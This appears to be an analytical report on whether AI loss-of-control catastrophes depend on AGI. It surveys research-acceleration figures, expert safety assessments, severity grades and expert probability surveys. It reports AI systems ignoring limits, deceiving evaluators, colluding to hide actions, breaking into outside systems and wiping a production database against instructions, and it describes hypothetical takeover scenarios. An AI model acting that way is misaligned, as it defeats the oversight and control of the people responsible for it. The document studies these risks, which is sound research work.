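OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, gives the most detailed figures on how much AI research agents can do alone. The company estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of the work of monitoring training runs but only 25% of the work of writing code for systems that serve models to users.

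Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that people may have changed which tasks they delegate, which could explain part of the rise. If half of the tasks were monitoring and half were serving code, agents would succeed 52% of the time at the October rates. If researchers then learned what agents were good at and made monitoring three-quarters of the total, the rate would rise to about 66% without any improvement in the agents.

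People still had nearly all the important ideas. The researchers who did the first stage of training for GPT-6 Astra credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some of them described working out ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and one credited it with key insights. Researchers on later stages of training and on safety monitoring credited people with everything. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep this advantage for long.

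Google DeepMind reached a more modest conclusion in its October safety report on the Gemini 4 Argon model. According to the Russian news report *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026), DeepMind found no significant overall acceleration of its research and rated the risk from such acceleration as low so far. AI wrote more than 75% of its production code, but people still had to work on about 88% of code changes. The share that researchers handed over completely to AI rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September.

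DeepMind also tracks its models' ability with an index built from 92 tests. The index rose by 0.091 points a month before April 2026 and by 0.118 a month afterwards, about 1.3 times as fast, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, so it could be noise. By the end of November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was crediting self-improvement with the recent leap in its models (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). The index result and his claim could both be true if the effect appeared between the two reports, but an interview is much weaker evidence than an index.

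METR spent about 11 weeks examining the same question at Anthropic and estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. If both central figures are right, AI accounts for 0.8 of the extra 1.0, and without it Anthropic's models would have been improving about 1.2 times as fast as before. DeepMind's 1.3 is at the bottom of METR's range for Anthropic, so the two companies may differ less than their headline figures do.

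METR had better access than outsiders usually get, but readers can't check most of its reasoning because Anthropic removed much of the evidence that METR found most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts, saying the details could help others go faster. METR also warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, which might exaggerate the real improvement. It gave very little weight to informal polls in which Anthropic's staff said that AI made them about 12 times as productive.

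None of these companies has a model that improves itself without people. McCandlish summarised METR as finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. So AI research can speed up noticeably without AGI, but there is no evidence yet on whether a system could run the whole process and still be too narrow to count as AGI.

### Finding weaknesses in security systems

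Cryptography provides the clearest example of a dangerous skill well ahead of general ability. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack on HAWK, a proposed US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers couldn't forge. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. The attack took about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing, and HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day.

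The attack effectively halves HAWK's key strength, measured in bits. Each extra bit doubles the attacker's work, so halving a strength of 128 bits would cut that work by a factor of about 18 billion billion.

Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the discovery hurt no one, and the review process existed to catch such flaws. But the same skill would be dangerous if someone used it against a scheme already in use and kept the result secret. A person chose the target and took part in the work, so people supplied some of the general ability. For the AGI-only test, this suggests that a catastrophe that needs only a broken security system doesn't need AGI.

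### How expert assessments have changed

The *International AI Safety Report*, written by a large group of experts and backed by some 30 countries, has assessed loss of control several times since 2024. Its conclusion has stayed much the same, but its reasons have changed a lot.

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) called loss-of-control scenarios hypothetical because AI systems at the time didn't exhibit them. Some researchers thought there had been little progress towards AI that could cause them. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), noted "modest advancement" in the relevant abilities. It held that loss of control would require abilities significantly beyond those of systems at the time, and there was broad agreement that those systems lacked the necessary abilities.

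Nine months later the experts published an update because AI was advancing too fast for a yearly report. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl) cites a study which found that the length of software tasks AI could complete with a 50% success rate grew from about 40 minutes of human work to over two hours between January and August 2025.

In the 2026 edition, the experts reported early signs of the relevant abilities, though not at levels that would allow loss of control. Agents failed at long tasks, lost track of their progress and couldn't reliably copy themselves, and none could combine the necessary abilities for long. The case for reassurance became that systems don't do these things well enough or all at once, rather than that they don't do them at all.

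Part of that assessment is already out of date. In the incidents that Anthropic examined, each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, which is still far short of operating for months while people try to shut the system down.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) defined loss of control as advanced AI systems "such as AGI" coming to operate outside human control. The 2026 Singapore Consensus uses nearly the same sentence without "such as AGI", though the change may be stylistic. Both versions call current abilities insufficient for loss of control.

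The evidence can also be insufficient. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, a review from October 2026, rated loss of control as only weakly plausible. It attributes this rating to immature evaluation methods and warns against reading it as a finding of low risk.

In the UN Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), co-chair Yoshua Bengio says the three conditions for loss of control (propensity, ability and opportunity) were all present in the OpenAI incident. The panel doesn't predict severe loss of control, but it also doesn't take its uncertainty as a sign that people will keep control.

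### Three grades of loss of control

Whether the 2026 incidents were losses of control depends on the definition. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) defines an agent as out of control if it does something its operator hasn't authorised, the action has a visible effect on the world, and nothing interrupts that effect. The Hugging Face breach easily meets this definition, but so would an agent that deleted one file against instructions. The definition therefore helps engineers but is nearly useless for distinguishing catastrophes from minor failures.

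Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), most of them at the safety organisation Apollo Research, grade events by severity, meaning how many people an event affects and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, but only 12 had enough detail for them to estimate the economic damage. They then divided the range into three grades:

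| Grade | What it covers | Does it need AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm, easy to contain, below about $1.4 billion | No. It has already happened |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage, hard but possible to contain | Probably not |
| Strict loss of control | Permanent harm to all of humanity, such as extinction | Possibly, if people resist |

The $1.4 billion is a US government threshold from 2011 for a cyberattack that counts as a national event, adjusted for inflation. Stix and colleagues don't count Deviation as loss of control, because every scenario they could price was far above the threshold, with the cheapest at about $30 billion. Neither Anthropic nor the UN panel describes losses anywhere near $1.4 billion, and the incidents ended without great expense, so on this scale they were Deviations.

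Eight of the 12 scenarios fall in the Bounded grade. In one of them, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure and resists removal, severely slowing hospitals and ports until people take the systems offline. The AI has to be very good at hacking and at staying in place, but it doesn't need to do most human jobs. The damage also depends heavily on what people had connected it to. A general-purpose model with strong hacking skills and weak office skills might be enough, so this scenario probably fails the AGI-only test.

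The other four scenarios end in human extinction and make up the Strict grade. One is Carlsmith's. He argued that it wouldn't require AGI, though a system that had to overcome a determined response would need a wide range of skills. That leaves Strict as the only grade that plausibly depends on AGI.

Stix and colleagues use economic damage to score both severity and persistence, so every scenario gets the same score on both scales. They defend this as reasonable for the scenarios they plotted, but it hides the case we could learn most about AGI from, in which a system does little damage but nobody can get rid of it. An agent that survived for a year on rented computers and cost its victims $10 million would count as a Deviation based on the damage, even though its persistence would be much more alarming.

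They also leave out human disempowerment because it is too uncertain, but a takeover in which people survive without any power is the case that most plausibly needs AGI. The classification in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) could cover such a takeover. It divides scenarios by whether regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible, and the impossible cases include futures in which people are alive but permanently marginalised.

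### The case that the AGI-only class is shrinking

By 2026, models that still make many mistakes at ordinary office work had ignored limits, deceived evaluators, cooperated to hide what they had done and broken into companies. In 2024, someone could argue that loss of control needed AGI because no existing system did any of the things it involved. Anyone arguing this now has to claim that loss of control requires systems to do these things better, for longer and in combination. These are differences of degree, and nobody has shown that reaching the required degree takes AGI.

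The Bounded grade contains most of the scenarios that researchers have described in any detail. What is missing seems to be persistence and a bad deployment, neither of which obviously requires breadth. If research automation keeps improving, the remaining gap could close quickly. thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, based on METR's findings, that AI might fully automate its own improvement in less than a year, though he calls this a naive extrapolation.

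The 2026 incidents are good evidence that the class of AGI-dependent risks is shrinking, if that class means risks today's AI cannot pose. They are much weaker evidence against the stronger claim that nothing short of AGI could ever cause a given catastrophe. They refute only the claim that all serious misbehaviour of this kind requires AGI, which few careful writers held.

### The case that early signs are not the catastrophe

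Anthropic's models have broken into outside systems, but this does not show that they are close to being able to seize power. The break-ins happened during security tests, which the company ran without the safeguards it puts on released models. Anthropic estimates that the safeguards on one of its public models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. Agents have also misbehaved in ordinary use, but the cases that Stix and colleagues describe, such as a coding agent that wiped a production database against instructions, were only Deviations. Most importantly, nobody was resisting the agents in an organised way, and the agents stopped when people intervened.

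Low reliability is a further obstacle. OpenAI's agents finish 35% of four-to-eight-hour research tasks on their own. If a plot needed ten tasks of that difficulty and each had to work the first time, the chance of success would be 0.35¹⁰, or about 1 in 36,000. If the agent could recognise each failure and had three independent attempts at every task, the chance would rise to about 4%. Allowing three attempts is generous for a plot, because a failed research attempt uses some computing time, while a failed break-in may alert the victim.

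On this view, existing systems lack the ability that made AGI seem necessary. A takeover needs a system that can cope with whatever its opponents try, including things outside its strengths. Mythos 5 acted for hours on a belief that its own evidence contradicted. A system that reasons like that would be dangerous because it is reckless in its work, but it would be bad at carrying out a conspiracy.

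The same arithmetic shows why this reassurance may not last. In March the agents succeeded at 13% of the same tasks, so their chance of ten successes in a row was about 1 in 725 million. By October that chance was about 20,000 times higher. With a 90% success rate per task, it would be 35%. Research tasks are only a rough stand-in for the steps of a takeover, but any long plan looks impossible until shortly before it becomes feasible.

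### What would favour each view

Neither more incidents like those of 2026 nor a year without any would do much to settle the disagreement. Both sides expect more incidents, and better monitoring, training or concealment would each produce a year without them.

A Bounded loss of control caused by a system that is plainly not AGI would be the strongest evidence that the class of AGI-dependent risks is shrinking. An example would be a hacking agent that couldn't run a small shop but stays active for weeks while its owners try to remove it. Waiting for such an incident is a bad plan. A weaker sign, which we could observe with much less harm, would be a system that carries out AI research from choosing the problem to checking the result but is poor at most other work.

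A persistent failure to combine abilities would support the other view. Agents might keep improving at each separate skill but still fail within hours whenever people tried to stop them, with only models that could also do nearly everything else lasting longer. Research automation might stall in a similar way, with agents running every experiment but people still having to decide which ones are worth running.

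Researchers could place models of very different breadth, including hacking specialists, in identical isolated networks against the same team of defenders and measure how long each model kept operating. If the specialists lasted about as long as the generalists, persistence wouldn't depend on general ability, and the main reason for thinking that a takeover needs AGI would be much weaker. If survival rose steeply with breadth, the experiment would support that reason, at least against defenders of that skill on a network of that size.

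## What surveys and probability estimates say about dependence on AGI

Nobody has run that experiment, so the rest of the evidence is opinion. Thousands of experts have estimated the probability of AI catastrophes, but no survey seems to have measured how far those catastrophes depend on AGI. To do so, a survey would need to ask each expert how likely a harm is in a world with AGI and how likely the same harm is in a world without it. Surveys so far have collected only one of these estimates or a blend of the two.

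### A survey of narrow and general AI

The closest attempt dates from 2022. Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining the Differential Risk from High-level Artificial Intelligence and the Question of Control*, asked experts in the public and private sectors to rate possible AI futures by likelihood and impact. Kilian, a graduate student at the time, also appealed for responses on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, in a post called *AI Alternative Futures*. The survey broke the future into 14 "dimensions", such as the speed of progress and the strength of governance, each with three or four options. *Definitions for Conditions*, the guide for respondents, describes four options for capability and generality:

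| Option | The AI it describes |
|---|---|
| Low | Only slightly more capable and general than the systems of the time |
| Moderate | Increasingly powerful across many cognitive tasks |
| High Narrow | Human-level or superhuman at most tasks, but with each system confined to its own domain |
| High general | As capable and general as people in every domain, and able to improve itself until it is superintelligent |

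"High general" combines generality with recursive self-improvement and a very fast rise to superintelligence, so comparing it with "High Narrow" does not isolate the danger of generality. An expert who rated "High general" as more dangerous might have been worried about the speed or about superintelligence, not generality. An expert who expected AGI to stay at a human level for decades had no suitable option.

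The survey also had a separate dimension for the speed of progress, so it counted speed twice. The worksheet that some respondents filled in, also called *AI Alternative Futures*, described the top option as human to superhuman "capability and generality" and left out self-improvement. Respondents who didn't look up the definition may have rated a different future from those who did.

The "High Narrow" option is also ambiguous. It refers to many specialised systems that together provide most of the services an AGI would. Tomašev and colleagues would call those systems a patchwork AGI if they coordinated themselves, so a respondent could reasonably think that both options described AGI.

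Kilian and colleagues report that respondents were more uncertain about a single powerful AI agent, confident that there would be many agents, and increasingly concerned about alignment failures and AI that seeks influence. Respondents rated how each option would affect society and security, not the chance of a catastrophe, so even a clean comparison would not have shown how likely a catastrophe is.

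In a reply on the forum, Kilian called the survey "rather ambiguous" and admitted that the impact questions were especially difficult to judge. The ratings are also dated, because the first version of the paper appeared about three weeks before ChatGPT, when "current systems" referred to much weaker systems than it does today.

### A large survey that left AGI out

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. The panel included people from the British and South Korean AI safety institutes, academics, and risk specialists from financial companies, according to MIT's *Prioritizing the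 risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

The experts considered 24 kinds of risk, and each expert rated only the ones they knew about. For each risk, they spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030. They did this once for "business as usual", in which nobody takes additional measures against AI risks, and once for a world with pragmatic, cost-effective measures.

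Under business as usual, the average estimated chance of a catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. It was 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities, 21% for weapons and cyberattacks, and 18% for the centralisation of power. For AI misalignment, the risk closest to the takeover scenario, it was about 17%. With pragmatic measures, the estimates fell to 9% for misalignment and 12% for each of the two highest risks.

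These alarming numbers depend on a broad definition of catastrophe, which includes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or a civilisation-scale intangible loss such as the global collapse of democracy. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some risks already cause more damage than that each year. A bad enough wave of AI-assisted fraud could therefore meet this definition without anything close to AGI. Forecasting tournaments with a much stricter definition, such as 800 million deaths, produced estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030.

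The 18 figures also can't be added up. If the risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, there would be an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030. Saeri and colleagues warn against this sort of calculation because they did not ask for a joint probability and the outcomes are probably correlated.

The study can't show how much any of these risks depends on AGI, because the experts gave a single probability for each risk, covering futures with and without AGI. Suppose two experts both put the chance of a catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks at 21%. One thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2030, and that the catastrophe has a 40% chance if it does and a 2% chance if it doesn't. The other thinks the chance is 21% either way. They give the same answer, although the first thinks the risk depends almost entirely on AGI and the second thinks it doesn't depend on AGI at all.

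It would have helped to also ask the experts how likely they thought AGI was by 2030. If an expert thought the chance was only 10%, then at most 10 of the 21 percentage points could come from worlds with AGI, even if AGI made the catastrophe certain. At least 11 points would have to come from the other 90% of worlds, so the chance of catastrophe without AGI would be at least 12%. This is only a lower limit, but it would show that the expert did not think AGI was necessary.

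The categories would still be too broad. "Dangerous capabilities" covers deception, weapons development, hacking and self-copying, and the harm can come from criminals, misaligned AI or accidents. Some of these routes to harm need much more general ability than others, but the category gets a single rating.

### A survey that put AGI in the question

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the largest survey of AI researchers, reports answers from 2,778 of them. Depending on how the question was worded, between 37.8% and 51.4% thought there was at least a one-in-ten chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or something equally bad.

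Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the survey, which he thought took the perspective of people who already feared extinction. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, one complaint was that some questions told respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist, meaning a machine that outperforms people at every task.

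The AGI-only test needs the chance of extinction both with and without AGI. The answer to a question like that gives only the first, for a system that nearly everybody would call AGI. A researcher who thought extinction was equally likely without such a system could give the same answer as one who thought it was impossible without one.

### An estimate that assumes dependence

*Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, a 2023 entry in an essay contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy, is one of the few attempts to put numbers on catastrophes with AGI and divide them by cause. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* defines AGI as AI that can readily do every economically valuable cognitive task as well as a human professional. It starts with two predictions from the forecasting site Metaculus: a 38% chance that the world's population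 falls by at least 10% within some five-year period before 2100, and a 46% chance that, if a global catastrophe occurs, an AI failure is the cause. It then takes a 65% chance of AGI by 2070 from a model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra:

chance of an AI catastrophe = 38% × 46% ≈ 17%

chance of an AI catastrophe if AGI is built = 17% / 65% ≈ 26%

The division is correct only if AI never causes a catastrophe in a world without AGI. Suppose that, of 100 possible worlds, 65 have AGI and 17 have an AI catastrophe. Dividing 17 by 65 counts all 17 catastrophes in the worlds with AGI and none in the other 35. That assumption is the strict version of the AGI-only test, applied to every AI catastrophe at once, and the essay gives no argument for it.

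Suppose that three of the 17 catastrophes happen in worlds without AGI. Then 14 of the 65 worlds with AGI suffer one, which is about 21.5%, and so do three of the 35 worlds without AGI, which is about 8.6%. The share of the risk due to AGI falls from 100% to 60%:

| AI catastrophes in the 35 worlds without AGI | Chance with AGI | Chance without AGI | Share due to AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 17 | 26.2% | 0% | 100% |
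| 1 of 17 | 24.6% | 2.9% | 88% |
| 3 of 17 | 21.5% | 8.6% | 60% |
| 5.95 of 17 | 17% | 17% | 0% |

Moving about six of the 17 points is enough to change the result from complete dependence on AGI to none. The forecasts don't show which row is right, because Metaculus asked about an AI failure but not whether the AI was an AGI.

The dates don't match either, because the calculation counts catastrophes up to 2100 but only AGI built by 2070. If an AGI built in 2080 causes a catastrophe in 2090, the catastrophe is one of the 17, but it happens in a world without AGI by 2070. The 26% would therefore be too high even if AGI were necessary for every AI catastrophe. The calculation would also treat a catastrophe caused by simple AI in 2040 as a catastrophe with AGI if AGI were built in 2060. The essay also gives the chance of AGI as *more than* 65%. If it were 80% and nothing else changed, the answer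 would be about 21%.

The rest of the essay divides the 26% by cause and by whether humanity could recover:

| | Loss of control | Other causes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential | 5.7% | 6.0% | 11.7% |
| Recoverable | 3.3% | 10.9% | 14.3% |
| Total | 9.1% | 16.9% | 26.0% |

The split comes from a tree of 16 scenarios, which vary by how fierce the competition is, how fast AI improves, whether one system or several lead, and whether the AI is aligned. The contestants guessed the probability of each branch, the chance that each catastrophe involves loss of control, and the chance that it is permanent. By their estimates, loss of control accounts for about a third of the catastrophes but almost half of the existential ones. They concluded that Open Philanthropy should give more attention to the other causes, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war.

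The 5.7% and the 6.0% both apply only to worlds with AGI, so they don't represent the risk that needs AGI and the risk that doesn't. The essay's categories also don't separate risks by whether they need AGI. It counts accidental escalation by automated military systems as loss of control, although narrow AI could cause it, and it counts a permanent dictatorship among the other causes, although a dictator might need AGI to make one permanent.

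The essay treats an error in the 26% as unimportant to its main recommendation because it would change every estimate by the same multiplier. That is true if the forecasters were simply too pessimistic, but not if some catastrophes happen without AGI, because those are probably not spread evenly across the table. Suppose all three percentage points moved out of the AGI worlds were misuse, which simpler AI makes easier. The total for other causes then falls from 16.9% to about 12.3%, and the existential part from 6.0% to about 4.4%, while loss of control stays at 5.7%. The recommendation still holds, since 4.4% is a lot, but loss of control becomes the larger existential risk.

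A commenter on the essay objected that defences such as early detection, quarantine and rapid vaccine production work against any pandemic, and that it was unclear how AI that wasn't superhuman could do the scariest things people had discussed. If that is right, the worst misuse does depend on something like AGI, and the top row of the earlier table is more accurate than it looks. The contestants replied that AI might help to create highly novel strains. Neither side estimated how likely such a pandemic would be without AGI.

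### The views behind the numbers

People disagree about these probabilities partly because they have different ideas of what AI is. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics, and found two clusters of belief. ("P(doom)" is slang for the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) People in one cluster see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to think that future systems won't have goals of their own, that we can always switch off an AI that behaves badly, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. People in the other see advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself.

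AI safety researchers gave the statement that we can always turn AI off an average rating of 1.29 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Academics gave it 2.93 and people in industry 2.71. Only about ten respondents were safety researchers, so their average is imprecise, but the gap is large.

Field did not ask for probabilities with and without AGI, but it is fairly clear how the two views would affect them. Someone who sees AI as a tool expects the danger to come from the people who use it. They would think a takeover about as unlikely with AGI as without it, and would expect the serious catastrophes to be ones that people could also cause with simpler tools. Someone who sees AI as an agent expects AGI to add a danger of its own, so they would give a much higher probability with AGI than without it.

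The written answers show that people can be sceptical about AGI and still worry about AI. One expert, asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, named the belief that it comes from rogue AI instead of slow, accumulating harms such as fake news, inequality and autonomous weapons. Another wrote that "Intelligence and Autonomy are orthogonal", meaning that a system can become more intelligent without acquiring aims. Of all respondents, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth agreed with both. Some of them may think the risks are real but exaggerated, while others may be worried about catastrophes that don't involve AGI. The survey doesn't show how many hold each view.

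Field suggests that much of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. Among experts who knew the term "scalable oversight", which refers to ways of supervising AI that is more capable than people, 15% thought we could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. But people who are already worried about AI are more likely to read about AI safety, so the worry may come before the knowledge. Some of the links are also weak. Rejecting the claim that the risks are overstated had a correlation of 0.23 with knowing about "instrumental convergence", the idea that almost any goal gives a system reasons to preserve itself. That accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. The response rate was also low, with about 90% of the people Field emailed not responding.

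Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, whatever else it can do. A system with only that ability would be AGI in Field's survey and "High Narrow" in Kilian's. An expert who thinks such a system is dangerous could therefore tell Field that AGI is dangerous and tell Kilian that narrow AI is.

### A question that would measure dependence

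A survey could measure dependence on AGI by asking about one harm in several worlds. The engineered pathogen from earlier would work: "What is the chance that, before 2037, a newly engineered pathogen kills more than ten million people within two years?" Each expert would answer for three worlds, using METR's definition of AGI:

| World | What the expert should suppose |
|---|---|
| With AGI | By the end of 2028, AI can do nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert, including projects that take months |
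| Just short of AGI | AI keeps improving, but no system, and no group of systems working together, reaches that level before 2037 |
| Today's AI | Nobody builds AI more capable than the best models of December 2026 before 2037 |

The difference between the first and last rows would show whether existing AI is enough to cause the harm. The difference between the first two rows would test the stronger claim that nothing short of AGI could cause it, or could do so with similar probability. Readers could calculate the added risk and the share due to AGI from each pair of answers. The middle row includes groups of systems to keep experts from counting a patchwork AGI there.

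The experts also need to know why AGI doesn't arrive. If they imagine that governments agreed to ban it, they will picture unusually cooperative governments, which would also be less likely to fight wars or develop biological weapons. The survey should specify that an unforeseen technical obstacle stops progress and that politics is otherwise the same. It should also instruct them to allow for catastrophes that AGI would prevent, even if that makes their probability with AGI lower than their probability without it.

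AI Impacts, which surveyed 2,778 researchers, randomly assigned respondents to different wordings of its questions, according to its *FAQ*. Three versions of its extinction question all produced medians of 5% or 10%. Random assignment would also work for testing dependence on AGI, with some experts answering only for a world with AGI and others only for a world without it. Nobody would then feel obliged to make the two answers differ. But experts' answers vary so much that small gaps would be hard to detect. If answers had a standard deviation of 20 points and 100 experts answered each version, the difference between the averages would have a margin of error of about 5.5 points either way, so a real gap of three points could easily be missed.

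Asking every expert about every world would be more precise, because it compares each person's answers with one another. If the differences between those answers had a standard deviation of 8 points, 200 experts would reduce the margin of error to about one point. Saeri and colleagues similarly had each expert rate the same risks with and without mitigation. The best design is probably to ask everyone about all three worlds in a random order, then check the result against the first answers alone, which nobody could have adjusted to fit their later ones.

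The organisers should publish the individual answers as well as the averages. Of the two experts who both said 21%, one would give 40% with AGI and 2% without it, and the other would give 21% in both cases. Their averages are 30.5% with AGI and 11.5% without it, so the share due to AGI is 62%, which describes neither expert's view. Asking each expert which step in the pathway would fail without AGI would also help, since a biologist could check an answer such as "nobody could grow the pathogen" but not a bare percentage.

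Experts would find some harms easier to estimate than others. For nuclear war, they could start from existing figures. The 2023 essay cites a 0.38% yearly chance of a nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia, and an 11% chance that an exchange would cause a severe nuclear winter. If these stayed constant, the chance of a severe nuclear winter over ten years would be about 0.4%, before accounting for any effect of AI. Experts have no such starting point for a takeover. Their answers would mostly reflect whether they see AI as a tool or an agent, so the survey should ask about that too.
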